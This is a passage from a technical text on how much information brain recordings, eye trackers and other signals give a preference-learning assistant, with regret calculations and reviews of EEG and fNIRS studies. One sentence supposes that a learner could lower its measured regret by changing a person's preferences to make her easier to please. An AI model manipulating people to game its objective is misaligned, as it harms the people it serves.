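Step 4 uses expected losses because actual acceptances would add noise without changing the average. In one run of 10,000 rounds, that noise alone gives the number of acceptances a standard deviation of about 50.

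The response table indexes responses by option rather than by round. If the two runs try the same options in a different order, they still get the same responses to each option, so much of the random variation cancels. This pairing does not bias the average, because each run on its own still has the correct distribution.

The greedy assistant is a useful test case because its regret should average 35.0 without a report on the halves and 15.0 with a correct one. The difference in regret between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 44, and pairing the runs reduces this to about 24. Estimating the saving of 20.0 with a standard error of 0.5 therefore takes about 7,700 repetitions with independent runs or 2,400 with paired ones. With only 200 repetitions, the standard errors would be 3.1 and 1.7.

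The simulation gives the signal's value to one algorithm, not V(Z). In the alignment bandit, for example, simulating Thompson sampling would show no gain from the option to ask. Simulating several algorithms helps because any policy's regret is an upper bound on the best policy's regret, apart from sampling error. We can therefore use the lowest simulated regrets as U₀ and U₁ in the bracket, but we still need lower bounds from another source.

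The simulation also assumes that the prior and the signal model are correct, because it draws both the person and the readings from them. Running it longer reduces the sampling error but doesn't test these assumptions. The program can measure the effect of a wrong prior by drawing θ from one prior and giving the learner another.

Regret can also vary widely around its average. Without a signal, the greedy assistant's regret averages 35.0 with a standard deviation of about 40, so some people lose far more than the average. *First-Order Bayesian Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2019) gives an extreme example in which losses change over time. For the first third of the horizon, option 1 loses 1 in each round and option 2 loses nothing. After that, option 2 loses 1 in every remaining round with probability 1/2; otherwise, neither option loses anything more.

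Thompson sampling initially chooses each option half the time. If there are no further losses, it ends up T/6 worse than always choosing option 2 (1,667 over 10,000 rounds). In the other case, it ends up about T/6 better than always choosing option 1, the better of the two fixed choices. Its average regret is close to zero, even though its regret is large half the time. A simulation should therefore report the average difference, the spread of differences across people, and the share of people for whom the signal made things worse.

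## Estimating the information in a real signal: brain recordings

Simulating a signal's value requires a signal model, which researchers have to estimate from data when the signal is a brain recording. They typically train a program called a decoder to guess a label from the recording, such as whether a person liked the image she was looking at, and report how often the decoder is right. The regret calculation instead requires an estimate of how much the recording reveals about A* beyond what the learner already knows.

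Most of the studies use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A few use functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines infrared light through the skull to track changes in blood flow. Those changes lag several seconds behind the brain activity that causes them.

### From accuracy to bits

Suppose a label is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and the decoder is right with probability q in either case. The label has an entropy of 1 bit, and the decoder's output carries

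I = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits

of information about it.

| Accuracy | Information per reading | Fewest readings that could carry 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.007 bits (0.005 nats) | 416 |
| 65% | 0.066 bits (0.046 nats) | 46 |
| 80% | 0.28 bits (0.19 nats) | 11 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits (0.37 nats) | 6 |

An 80% decoder is twice as far above chance as a 65% decoder, but it carries four times as much information.

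The last column is a minimum because n readings with independent errors can't carry more than n times the information in one. In practice the assistant would need more. For example, it could split the eight options into halves in three different ways, so that three yes/no answers identify the favourite, and take a majority vote of the readings for each answer. At 65% accuracy, it would need about 140 readings in total to identify the favourite 95% of the time.

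The formula fails when the labels are unbalanced. If a person likes 90% of the images, a decoder that always outputs "liked" is 90% accurate but carries zero bits. With balanced labels, the formula gives the least information that a decoder of that accuracy can carry. For example, a decoder that identifies every "yes" case but only 60% of the "no" cases is 80% accurate and carries 0.40 bits, compared with the formula's 0.28. Confidence scores can also add information. If they show which half of the outputs is 95% reliable and which half is 65% reliable, the decoder carries 0.39 bits on average.

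### Bits about a label and bits about the favourite

These figures describe information about the label, which may be worth much less than the same amount of information about A*. Suppose a person ranks the eight options from best to worst, with every order equally likely, and a perfect decoder reveals whether she prefers option 1 or option 2. The decoder provides 1 bit about that preference but only 0.25 bits about her favourite of the eight, because six times out of eight her favourite is neither of those two. At 65% accuracy, it provides 0.016 bits about her favourite.

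The gap is wider if the decoder reads the person's response to a single suggestion. In the running example, even the actual response to the first suggestion carries only 0.0032 bits about the favourite. The output of a decoder that identifies that response with 80% accuracy carries 0.28 bits about the response but only 0.0011 bits about the favourite.

### Estimating the information from data

A confusion matrix counts how often each label y occurs with each decoder output ŷ. Dividing the counts by the number of trials gives estimated probabilities, and the information is

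I = Σ p(y,ŷ) log₂ [ p(y,ŷ) / ( p(y) p(ŷ) ) ].

This works for unbalanced labels and uneven errors, but chance patterns in the counts make the estimate too high on average. For a useless decoder with r labels and c outputs, the excess is about (r − 1)(c − 1)/(2n) nats after n trials. With four labels, four outputs and 100 trials, such a decoder appears to carry 0.065 bits on average, about as much as a yes/no decoder with 65% accuracy actually carries.

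Sampling error is also large. If a yes/no decoder gets 65 of 100 trials right, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 56% to 74%. Those accuracies correspond to 0.009 and 0.18 bits of information, a twentyfold range.

The estimate also depends on the decoder. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from ten people, who each rated 130 generated images as satisfying or unsatisfying. A small neural network decoded the ratings with 70.2% accuracy, which converts to 0.12 bits. A large model pretrained on other EEG data reached 80.68%, or 0.29 bits, from the same recordings. By the data-processing inequality, the recording carries at least as much information as any decoder's output, so the higher figure is the better estimate. However, choosing the best of several decoders by their test results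 inflates the estimate slightly.

A decoder that outputs probabilities allows a more direct estimate. Let L be its average log loss on new data, meaning the average of −ln q(A*|Z), where q(A*|Z) is the probability it gave to the true favourite. Then

I(A*;Z) ≥ H(A*) − L.

The two sides differ by the average divergence between the true posterior and the decoder's probabilities, which can't be negative. A lower bound is the safe choice because overestimating the information would make the regret bound too low.

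To find what the recording adds to evidence X that the learner already has, such as past responses, an analyst can train one predictor on X alone and another on X and Z together:

I(A*;Z|X) ≈ L(X) − L(X,Z).

Both losses overstate the entropies they estimate, so their difference may be too high or too low. A weak predictor for X alone makes the recording look more useful than it is. Zhang and colleagues compared parts of the EEG cap in this way. Without the frontal electrodes, accuracy fell from 80.68% to 75.88%, which suggests that those electrodes add about 0.09 bits to what the others provide.

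### How much information a sample can prove

Some estimators avoid modelling the probabilities. They train a function f(a,z) to give high scores to pairs that belong together and low scores to shuffled pairs, where the recording comes from a different trial. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then gives a lower bound:

I(A*;Z) ≥ E[ f(A*,Z) ] over true pairs − ln E[ exp f(A*,Z) ] over shuffled pairs.

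The last term is hard to estimate because a few very rare pairs with high scores can dominate the average of the exponential. McAllester and Stratos (2018) point out in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that N samples have at least a one in four chance of missing an event with probability 1/N. If the sample misses these rare pairs, the information estimate is too high. A cautious estimate has to allow for this, so it can't exceed ln N nats.

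McAllester and Stratos prove a similar limit for any method that gives a lower bound valid with 99% confidence whatever the distribution of the data. From N ≥ 50 samples, the bound it reports will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with a probability of at least 96%. The number of samples needed therefore grows exponentially with the amount of information, as *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) also notes. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof of an earlier, more optimistic claim for MINE, a neural-network estimator.

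For 1,000 samples the limit is 18.8 nats (27 bits). The running example falls well below this, because the recording can carry at most 2.08 nats about the favourite. But to prove that a recording carries 100 bits about a detailed description of someone's values, a method with this guarantee would need at least 90 trillion samples. Methods without the guarantee can still give useful estimates, and McAllester and Stratos recommend estimating the information as the difference between two predictors' losses.

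### Does the recording add to the labels or replace them?

A recording that only helps the learner guess a person's answer adds nothing if the learner already has that answer, as with the camera that reported whether she looked pleased. The recording may still be useful in place of an answer she can't or won't give. Measuring the information it adds requires comparing what the learner can infer with and without the recording, given everything else it knows.

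*Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) tested whether EEG helps a decoder pick the more positive of two sentences. It used existing recordings from 12 people who read about 400 sentences from film reviews. The decoder was right 79.3% of the time from the text alone, 82.9% with text and EEG, and 75.4% when random numbers replaced the EEG. If errors are symmetric, the EEG adds about 0.08 bits per pair over the text alone.

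That gain measures what the text model missed, not anything personal to the readers, because the label is a fixed sentiment rating for each sentence. Once the sentence is known, the recording can't add information about the label. A better text model would reduce the gain. Harada and Oseki also tested whether EEG can replace labels by training a language model to write positive reviews, using either decoded preferences or human ratings of the same 506 pairs. The decoded preferences worked about as well as the human ratings, but so did preferences from the text-only decoder.

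*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* (2026) comes closer to measuring added information about people's own preferences. Twenty-one people compared pairs of responses from a model that handles both images and text. The researchers combined the EEG with a reward model, which is trained to predict which response people prefer. The combination did not predict preferences better than the reward model alone. Adding real EEG worked better than adding random noise, but perhaps only because it harmed the predictions less. The EEG may still contain useful information that was lost because the two were combined poorly.

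fNIRS studies have so far tested decoding against labels that a computer can already produce. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot arm, a simulated lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. Their decoders predicted how well the agent was performing, as judged by near-optimal programs and not by the participants. The average F1 score was 67% for two classes and 46% for three.

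An F1 score combines the share of a decoder's "yes" outputs that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds. Converting the score to bits requires the confusion matrix. On balanced data, a decoder that always outputs "yes" has an F1 score of 67% for that class but carries zero bits. A 67% score averaged over both classes corresponds to about 0.085 bits if the errors are symmetric.

Two features of the study make the added information harder to judge. In the tasks where people only watched, the agent started well and then failed for the rest of the episode, so elapsed time also helps predict the label. The readings also came from windows of five to seven seconds that started every one or two seconds, so neighbouring readings share more than half of their data, and calculations that assume independent errors don't apply.

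### Robots that learn from brain signals

When people notice a mistake, their EEG shows a characteristic response called an error-related potential. *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (2019) first simulated this feedback with a judge whose accuracy the researchers could set, then used real EEG to train an agent on navigation tasks. The simulated judge is useful because the information in its feedback is known exactly.

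Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to move an object around obstacles. They replayed EEG from 12 people through decoders that were mostly 70% to 90% accurate. That accuracy gives 0.12 to 0.53 bits per reading if errors are symmetric and the labels are balanced. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time with this feedback, never with a sparse reward that covered only success and collisions, and 54% of the time with a hand-written reward that also guided its path.

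The feedback here replaces the hand-written reward. The 12 people had watched a different robot, so a replayed recording can carry information about the simulated arm only if the program picks recordings that match the arm's latest action. In that case the simulator already contains the information about whether the action was a mistake. Kim and colleagues describe how they streamed the recordings to the decoder, but they don't give a rule for matching them to the arm's actions.

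Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same EEG data and varied the weight of the feedback in the reward. The success rate was 22% with the sparse reward alone, 37% with a feedback weight of 0.3 and 14% with a weight of 0.5, though the standard deviations were around 40 percentage points. The recordings carried the same information at every weight, so a success rate can't measure that information. A Bayesian learner has no such weight to choose, because the decoder's accuracy determines how far each reading should shift its beliefs.

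Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*. Using fNIRS data from 21 people, they trained a simulated robot with and without the decoded signal. Both versions learned from the same recorded robot movements and task rewards. The signal helped when it adjusted the robot's estimates of how good each action was, but made little or no difference when it adjusted the reward. It helped most at the start of training and stopped helping once the robot had learned much of the task.

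The researchers also flipped the decoder's outputs at random, and the gains shrank, which suggests that the signal caused the gains. But a yes/no output flipped half the time carries zero bits. At a noise setting of 0.5, performance with the yes/no decoder fell to about the level of the three-class decoder, which still beat the version without any signal in most of the watching conditions. Some of the gain may therefore come from how the method adjusts learning, or from the decoder's confidence score, which also enters the calculation. The study measures improvement on top of the task reward, but its labels come from near-optimal programs, and the researchers acknowledge that the labels may not match what the participants thought.

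| Study | People | Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harada and Oseki | 12 | Text with and without EEG | Information added to an imperfect text model |
| *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* | 21 | Reward model with and without EEG | Added information about preferences; no gain found |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 | EEG decoder against people's own ratings | Replacement of ratings |
| Santaniello and colleagues, decoding | 25 | fNIRS decoder against computed labels | Replacement of labels |
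| Santaniello and colleagues, robot learning | 21 | Robot training with and without fNIRS | Improvement on top of the task reward |
| Kim and colleagues, both studies | 12 | EEG feedback against other rewards | Replacement of a hand-written reward |

### The case for brain data

The forum post *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* argues that brain recordings could give AI systems more and better evidence about what people value. A person answering questions for half an hour would produce far more data with a recording device than without one. The data might also be better because they reflect how she thinks as well as what she says, so they could rule out some explanations of her values that fit her words and behaviour equally well.

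In the post, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger asks how much meaningful data, excluding noise, a person would produce in those 30 minutes. The study by Zhang and colleagues allows a rough estimate for one narrow question, whether the person is satisfied. Each two-second reading from 64 electrodes, sampled 1,000 times a second, consists of 128,000 numbers and carries about 0.29 bits about the answer. A trial lasts about 28 seconds, so half an hour of trials provides about 19 bits. Pressing a button in the same trials provides 64 bits. A rating from 1 to 10 could provide up to 3.3 bits per answer, and Hubinger leaves open whether brain data would be much better than such a rating.

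The post also points out that researchers would have to "ground" brain signals by learning which reactions they correspond to. Most of the studies test this step, using labels already available from a button press or a computer. They don't test the more ambitious claim that recordings reveal values people can't express. Researchers could test that claim by predicting a person's later choices from her earlier choices and ratings, with and without her recordings.

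A commenter on the post asks for methods with a principled argument that more data will lead to better outcomes. Blackwell's theorem provides such an argument, but only for a learner that makes optimal decisions and has a correct model of the recording.

### From one study to a regret estimate

None of these studies derives a regret bound for its brain signal, so an estimate must combine a study's accuracy with a separate model of preferences. The data from Zhang and colleagues are convenient for this because the labels are balanced and come from the participants.

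Suppose that before the first suggestion, the eight-option assistant shows the person a picture of options 1–4 and decodes from her EEG whether she is satisfied. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- **Meaning of the reaction:** she is satisfied exactly when the picture includes her favourite. The study used generated images, not menus.
- **Accuracy:** the decoder is right 80.68% of the time for her, whichever answer is true, and the assistant knows this. The study's figure is an average over ten people.
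- **No other answer:** she doesn't also state her answer. In the study, people pressed a button just after the recording, and a truthful press would leave the recording with nothing to add.
- **Preferences:** the prior and the acceptance rates are those of the running example.
- **Policy and horizon:** the assistant is greedy and makes 10,000 suggestions.

The reading carries 0.29 bits (0.20 nats), so the entropy falls from 2.08 to 1.88 nats and the information-ratio bound falls from 288 to 274.

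We can calculate the greedy assistant's regret directly. The reading makes the half it favours 4.2 times as likely as the other, which gives each option in that half a head start of about 7.1 acceptances. The assistant's regret averages 19.4 when the reading is right and 65.0 when it is wrong, because the assistant then has to rule out the four options the reading wrongly favoured. Overall, regret averages 28.2 with the reading and 35.0 without it, so the recording saves 6.8 acceptances. For the best possible policy, the bounds from Fano's inequality put the saving between 0 and about 26.

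The assumed accuracy is probably too high. Zhang and colleagues dropped trials in which people changed their rating on a second look, and kept 100 of the 130 images. If the decoder were no better than chance on the other 30, its accuracy over all 130 would be 73.6%, it would provide 0.17 bits, and the saving would be 4.1 acceptances.

The same decoder is worth far more if it replaces the person's responses. Suppose she can't press a button or speak, and the assistant has to decode every acceptance and rejection from her EEG. We also have to assume that the decoder works equally well on reactions to suggestions and that its errors are independent from round to round.

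| Evidence the assistant receives | Regret of the greedy assistant |
|---|---|
| None | 875 |
| A decoded version of every response | 93 |
| Every response | 35.0 |
| Every response and a decoded version of it | 35.0 |
| Every response, after one decoded reaction to half the menu | 28.2 |

A brain recording could save at most 35 acceptances over 10,000 suggestions for someone who can respond in the usual way, and the recording session in the study took about an hour and a half. Decoding would save about 780 acceptances for someone who can't respond at all. Zhang and colleagues intended it for people with severe speech or motor impairments.

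## When the signal is biased or misread

The estimate for the brain recording assumed that the assistant's model uses the decoder's true accuracy. The regret bounds depend on a similar assumption, because they count the information expected under the learner's own model. In the earlier two-option example, suppose a signal identifies the favourite correctly 60% of the time, but the assistant's model puts its accuracy at 90%. Under that model, the signal carries 0.53 bits and lowers the bound over 10,000 rounds from 83 to 57. It actually carries 0.03 bits, which would lower the bound only to 82.

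### The log score of a misread signal

A learner's log score is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth. Let p(a|z) be the correct posterior after reading z and q(a|z) the learner's posterior, and suppose the prior is correct. The expected gain in log score from the signal is

G = E[ ln q(A*|Z) − ln p(A*) ].

Adding and subtracting ln p(A*|Z) splits this into two parts:

G = E[ ln( p(A*|Z)/p(A*) ) ] − E[ ln( p(A*|Z)/q(A*|Z) ) ]
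= I(A*;Z) − E[ D( p(·|Z) ‖ q(·|Z) ) ].

The first part is the true mutual information, and the second is the expected divergence between the correct posterior and the assumed one. As in the earlier bound from a decoder's log loss, the gain can't exceed the true information. If the divergence is larger than the information, the signal makes the learner's beliefs worse.

In the example, the correct posterior gives the named option 0.6, but the assistant gives it 0.9. The divergence is 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.1) = 0.45 bits, so the gain is 0.03 − 0.45 = −0.42 bits. A little overconfidence would do less harm, since the gain is positive as long as the assistant believes the accuracy is between 50% and about 69%.

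### Why a harmless error becomes harmful

If the assistant starts by giving the two options equal probability, it suggests the one the signal indicates, whether it treats the signal as 60% or 90% accurate. In a single round, its expected loss falls from 0.05 to 0.04 either way. The poor log score makes no difference, because the choice depends only on which option it gives the higher probability.

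The error matters once responses arrive. When the signal names the wrong option, an assistant that reads the signal correctly needs a net three responses to overturn it, while an overconfident one needs 11. Over 10,000 rounds, regret averages 5.00 without the signal. The signal lowers this by 0.19, to 4.81, if the assistant reads it correctly, but raises it by 1.56, to 6.56, if the assistant believes the 90% figure.

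In this example, the assistant keeps learning no matter which option it suggests. Overconfidence can do more damage when the assistant has to try an option to learn about it. Suppose a person accepts her usual restaurant half the time, and will either always accept a new one or never accept it, with equal probability. Suggesting the new restaurant once reveals which. The assistant also has a signal about the new restaurant, which is again 60% accurate, but the assistant believes it is 90% accurate.

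With one suggestion left, the assistant should try the new restaurant only if the signal is favourable, and it does this under either belief. The signal then adds 0.05 acceptances on average. With five suggestions left, the new restaurant is worth trying even after an unfavourable signal, because there is a 40% chance that she will accept it every time. The overconfident assistant puts this chance at 10%, so after an unfavourable signal it never tries the new restaurant. On average, it gains 0.65 acceptances over always suggesting the usual restaurant, while an assistant with no signal gains 1.00. As with an overconfident prior, it never gets the evidence that would correct its mistake.

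### Errors that every reading shares

Suppose the badly fitted headset from earlier reverses a yes/no preference in 20% of people, and every reading from such a person repeats the mistake. Let U be the answer that an endless series of readings would give, which is right for 80% of people. Each reading is a noisy copy of U, so the data-processing inequality gives

I(A*; Z₁, …, Zₙ) ≤ I(A*;U) = 0.28 bits,

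however many readings the learner takes.

A learner that assumes independent errors will still become increasingly certain. If each reading matches U 75% of the time, each reading is right 65% of the time overall. After 100 readings, a learner that treats them as independent typically gives one answer odds of tens of trillions to one, and that answer is wrong for a fifth of people. The learner's expected gain in log score is −7.9 bits, and each further reading lowers it by 0.09 bits.

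An assistant that also sees acceptances eventually recovers. In the two-option example, its regret averages about 32 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 5.00 without the headset and 3.4 for a learner that allows for the shared mistake. If the assistant never sees acceptances or any other evidence of reward, it can't recover. Even the best policy suggests the wrong option to a fifth of people forever, so its regret grows by 0.02 per round on average, reaching 200 over 10,000 rounds.

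Regret grows linearly whenever the total information can't reach H(A*) and the learner has no other evidence. For example, with eight options and at most 1 bit of information, the earlier bound from Fano's inequality gives a regret of at least 333 over 10,000 rounds.

Data from many people can help separate one person's bias from another's, but it doesn't help identify a bias that everyone shares. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves that a learner can recover the unbiased factors behind people's preferences under certain conditions, including that no spurious factor influences everybody.

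### Preferences that a signal cannot separate

Two different preferences, θ₁ and θ₂, can produce the same signal. If p(z|θ₁) = p(z|θ₂) for every reading z, the signal doesn't change the ratio of θ₁'s probability to θ₂'s from its prior value, as happened with the expert's records. This ambiguity adds to regret only if θ₁ and θ₂ have different best actions.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that if a learner doesn't know how rational a person is, it can't rule out any reward function, even if it can predict everything the person will do. The paper describes a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For every reward function, some planner produces the person's behaviour. Whatever the learner then does, there is a reward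 function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Someone who competently pursues a reward function R behaves exactly like someone with the opposite reward function, −R, and a planner that reverses its goal. The second description is barely longer than the first, so a simplicity prior hardly favours R over −R. Some of the simplest descriptions make no sense as accounts of a person, such as one in which the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.

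Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that any description people would find reasonable is more complex than these, because it has to specify the biases in detail. Their results depend on the choice of programming language, and they acknowledge that one could design a language in which the simplicity theorem is false.

People still infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. The paper attributes this to shared "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Defining the reward as an acceptance, as the running example does, is one such assumption.

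Some ambiguity about the reward function remains even when the planner is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that expert behaviour reveals a reward function only up to a "shaping" term, however rich the data. Shaping assigns a number to each situation and adds the discounted change in that number to the reward at each step. It doesn't change the best policy in the original environment, so it adds no regret there, but a learner that uses the same reward function in an environment with different dynamics may choose badly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out the exact ambiguity for several standard models of behaviour and concludes that eliminating it completely will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

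Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, give an example of a bias that can be harmless or serious. An observer watches a person try several options but sees only her choices. The person perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option with success rate μ therefore seems to her to succeed at a rate of v + (u − v)μ, and she behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose options really have those rates. Her choices therefore carry zero information about whether she is biased. If u is larger than v, her ranking of the options is still correct and the observer can learn it, but if u is smaller than v, her ranking is reversed.

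### Comparisons, attention and approval

Comparisons are similarly ambiguous. When people split evenly between two options, the options may be equally good, or people may have missed an important difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log odds of choosing one option as η + βΔ. Here Δ is the difference in reward after careful thought, β is how much attention people pay to it, and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the first option. Comparisons reveal only the total, which stays the same if β is halved and Δ is doubled.

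A learner that ignores differences in attention can pick the wrong favourite even if most people choose the better option in each pair. In an example from Xing, options A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the difference between B and C is much easier to notice than the others. The log odds in favour of the better option could be 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C. Fitting one score per option with the usual logistic model gives about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, which ranks B first. More comparisons only make the learner more certain of this ranking.

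A second kind of signal can remove some of the ambiguity. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) measures ambiguity by the volume of the set of reward functions that fit the feedback, so a second type of feedback helps if it excludes some of the functions that the first type leaves. Xing analysed 31,854 judgements by 25 people about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Each answer carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true difference was known, which is rarely possible with preferences.

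Adding a signal doesn't help if both signals measure the wrong thing. Suppose a scanner identifies without error which of eight options a person wants most. On reflection, 70% of people would also approve of that option most, and the rest would approve most of one of the other seven, each equally likely. The scan carries 3 bits about what the person wants but only 1.28 bits about what she would approve of, and repeating it adds nothing. If she accepts or rejects suggestions based only on what she wants, her responses add nothing either.

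An assistant that always suggests the option the person wants has no regret if the reward is acceptance. If the reward is instead the person's considered approval, and the best option again leads the others by 0.10, the assistant's regret is 300 over 10,000 rounds. A regret bound calculated from acceptances doesn't limit this regret.

### Signals the learner can influence

Shufaro and colleagues assume that a learner can gather outside information regardless of what has happened so far. They list this as a limitation because a learner's actions may change the quality, quantity and price of the information. This influence is especially damaging if the learner's model omits it.

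Suppose an eye tracker reports which of the eight options the person looked at longest, but people look longest at whatever the assistant has just suggested. The assistant treats the report as the weak hint from earlier, which matches the person's favourite 17.4% of the time regardless of what the assistant suggests. Each report therefore multiplies the assistant's odds for the suggested option against any other by 1.47, while a rejection divides them by only 1.22. A greedy assistant becomes more confident in its first suggestion even when the person rejects it, and repeats it forever. Its regret over 10,000 rounds is 875, the same as for random choice, compared with 35.0 without the eye tracker.

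The signal model p(z|θ,a,y) solves this particular problem because it includes the assistant's action. The reading depends only on that action, so a learner with the correct model would give the reading no weight. Partial influence is harder to model. In the data on rotated bars, each extra second of looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, about as much as one step of real difference. As Xing points out, people may look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it, and they may also choose it because they looked at it longer. An assistant that controls what people look at needs to know the size of each effect, which this kind of data can't determine.

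The learner may change the person's preferences as well as the signal. If repeated suggestions alter what she likes, θ is no longer fixed, and the bounds don't apply because they compare the learner with a single optimal action. The learner could then reduce its measured regret by making her easier to please.

### Learning whether to trust a source

One remedy is to treat the signal's reliability as another unknown. Jarne Ornia and colleagues do this for their learner that sees only an expert's outcomes, after first examining a learner that trusts the expert completely. As data accumulate, the trusting learner's beliefs settle on the models whose best action has outcomes closest, in KL divergence, to the ones it sees. If the expert makes occasional mistakes, the learner usually still finds the true model, but takes longer. If an adversary supplies a large enough share of the outcomes, the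 learner becomes confident in the wrong model and its regret grows linearly.

Simulations matched this analysis. When the expert almost always chose at random among the wrong actions, its data gave no improvement. When an adversary chose most of the outcomes, regret was higher than with no data at all. With a large enough share of good outcomes, regret per round still fell to zero in both cases.

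To guard against bad experts, the learner keeps a joint belief about θ and the expert's policy πₑ, the probability that the expert takes each action. The probability of an expert outcome y is then

p(y|θ,πₑ) = Σₐ πₑ(a) p(y|θ,a).

The exact update is usually infeasible, so the program approximates its beliefs with a weighted sample of possible pairs (θ, πₑ). In each round, it can learn from either its own outcome or the expert's. It estimates how much information each would provide about A*, accounting for its uncertainty about the expert, and uses the more informative one.

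Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested this with 500 candidate models and 20 actions. The expert took the best action half the time and otherwise chose at random. They compared the new method with a learner that used only its own outcomes and one that trusted the expert.

| How the models differed | Learner that trusted the expert | Learner that modelled the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome distributions, assigned to different actions | Ignored the expert; regret similar to the others | Ignored the expert; regret similar to the others |
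| Different distributions, and the true model's best action always yields 2 | High regret that persisted | Recognised the problem and used its own outcomes |

The method avoided the harm from trusting the expert, but it may have missed much of the benefit. In the second case, about half of the expert's outcomes are 2, which is very unlikely under the other 499 models. By a rough calculation, a learner that updates exactly from a uniform prior over the expert's policies should give the true model a probability of about 99% after ten expert outcomes. A learner that turns to its own outcomes instead may be discarding useful evidence, perhaps because of the approximations.

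The method also assumes that the expert's policy never changes and that the expert can't invent outcomes. A faulty sensor may not meet either condition.

A learner that has to infer a signal's reliability can learn less from each reading, even when its model of that reliability is correct. If a yes/no signal is equally likely to be 90% or 10% accurate, one reading carries no information about the preference until the learner has other evidence about which accuracy is right. Comparing the readings with each other isn't enough, because readings that share one mistake can agree as perfectly as readings from a perfect signal.

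### Calibration tests and interventions

A more direct check is to compare the signal with known answers that were not used to fit the signal model. If the average log score on these held-out trials is worse than the prior's, the learner's current interpretation of the signal leaves it worse informed than having no signal. Large errors in the claimed accuracy take far fewer trials to detect than small ones. If a signal is 60% accurate, about 15 trials are typically enough to give odds of 100 to 1 against a claimed accuracy of 90%. If it is 55% accurate, reaching the same odds against a claimed accuracy of 60% typically takes about 900.

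The trials also need to cover enough people. In the headset example, a long test on one person would show an accuracy of either 75% or 25%, never the average of 65%, and a test on a few people could easily miss the fault. The trials should also be run under the conditions in which the assistant will use the signal, especially if the assistant's suggestions affect the readings.

A successful test shows only that the model predicts the answers used in the test. A scan that detects wanting will pass the test if the answers also reflect wanting. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that if an analyst makes wrong assumptions, the rewards inferred from behaviour can be wrong even when the model fits that behaviour perfectly.

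Sometimes the learner can find a bias by changing what the person experiences. Biechy and colleagues study confirmation bias, which makes people tend to perceive a failure as a success when they already expect the option to succeed. In their simulations, an observer deliberately made the chosen option fail. Unbiased users soon stopped choosing it, while biased users continued. About 16 rounds were enough to distinguish the two groups if the observer controlled the user's choices, and 27 if it did not. In the second version, an unbiased user experienced about ten forced failures on average. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use and say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. The test also cannot detect a bias that makes people sometimes miss successes but never mistake failures for successes.

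### Discounting the signal

A learner can also give the signal less weight. At half weight, each reading changes the log odds half as much, so a signal the learner believes to be 90% accurate moves its belief from 50% to 75%. The table below shows the effect of one reading in the two-option example, with regret over 10,000 rounds.

| Weight | Belief in the named option | Gain in log score if 90% accurate | Gain in log score if 60% accurate | Regret if 90% accurate | Regret if 60% accurate |
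|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 90% | 0.53 bits | −0.42 bits | 2.09 | 6.56 |
| Half | 75% | 0.43 bits | −0.05 bits | 2.54 | 5.19 |
| Quarter | 63% | 0.26 bits | 0.03 bits | 3.46 | 4.81 |
| None | 50% | 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Giving the signal half weight adds 0.45 to regret if the signal is 90% accurate, as the assistant believes, and reduces regret by 1.37 if it is only 60% accurate. A Bayesian learner that considered the two accuracies equally likely would give a single reading exactly this weight, because their average is 75%.

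In the logistic choice model, lowering the slope β has a similar effect, because it makes each choice weaker evidence. Earlier methods set β by the type of feedback or the annotator's expertise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead adjusts β for the particular responses a person is judging, so the learner can discount the judgements most likely to be biased and keep the rest at full weight.

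Discounting every reading by a fixed amount does little to address errors that the readings share. With the 100 headset readings at half weight, the learner would still typically end up with odds of about five million to one, and would still be wrong for a fifth of people.
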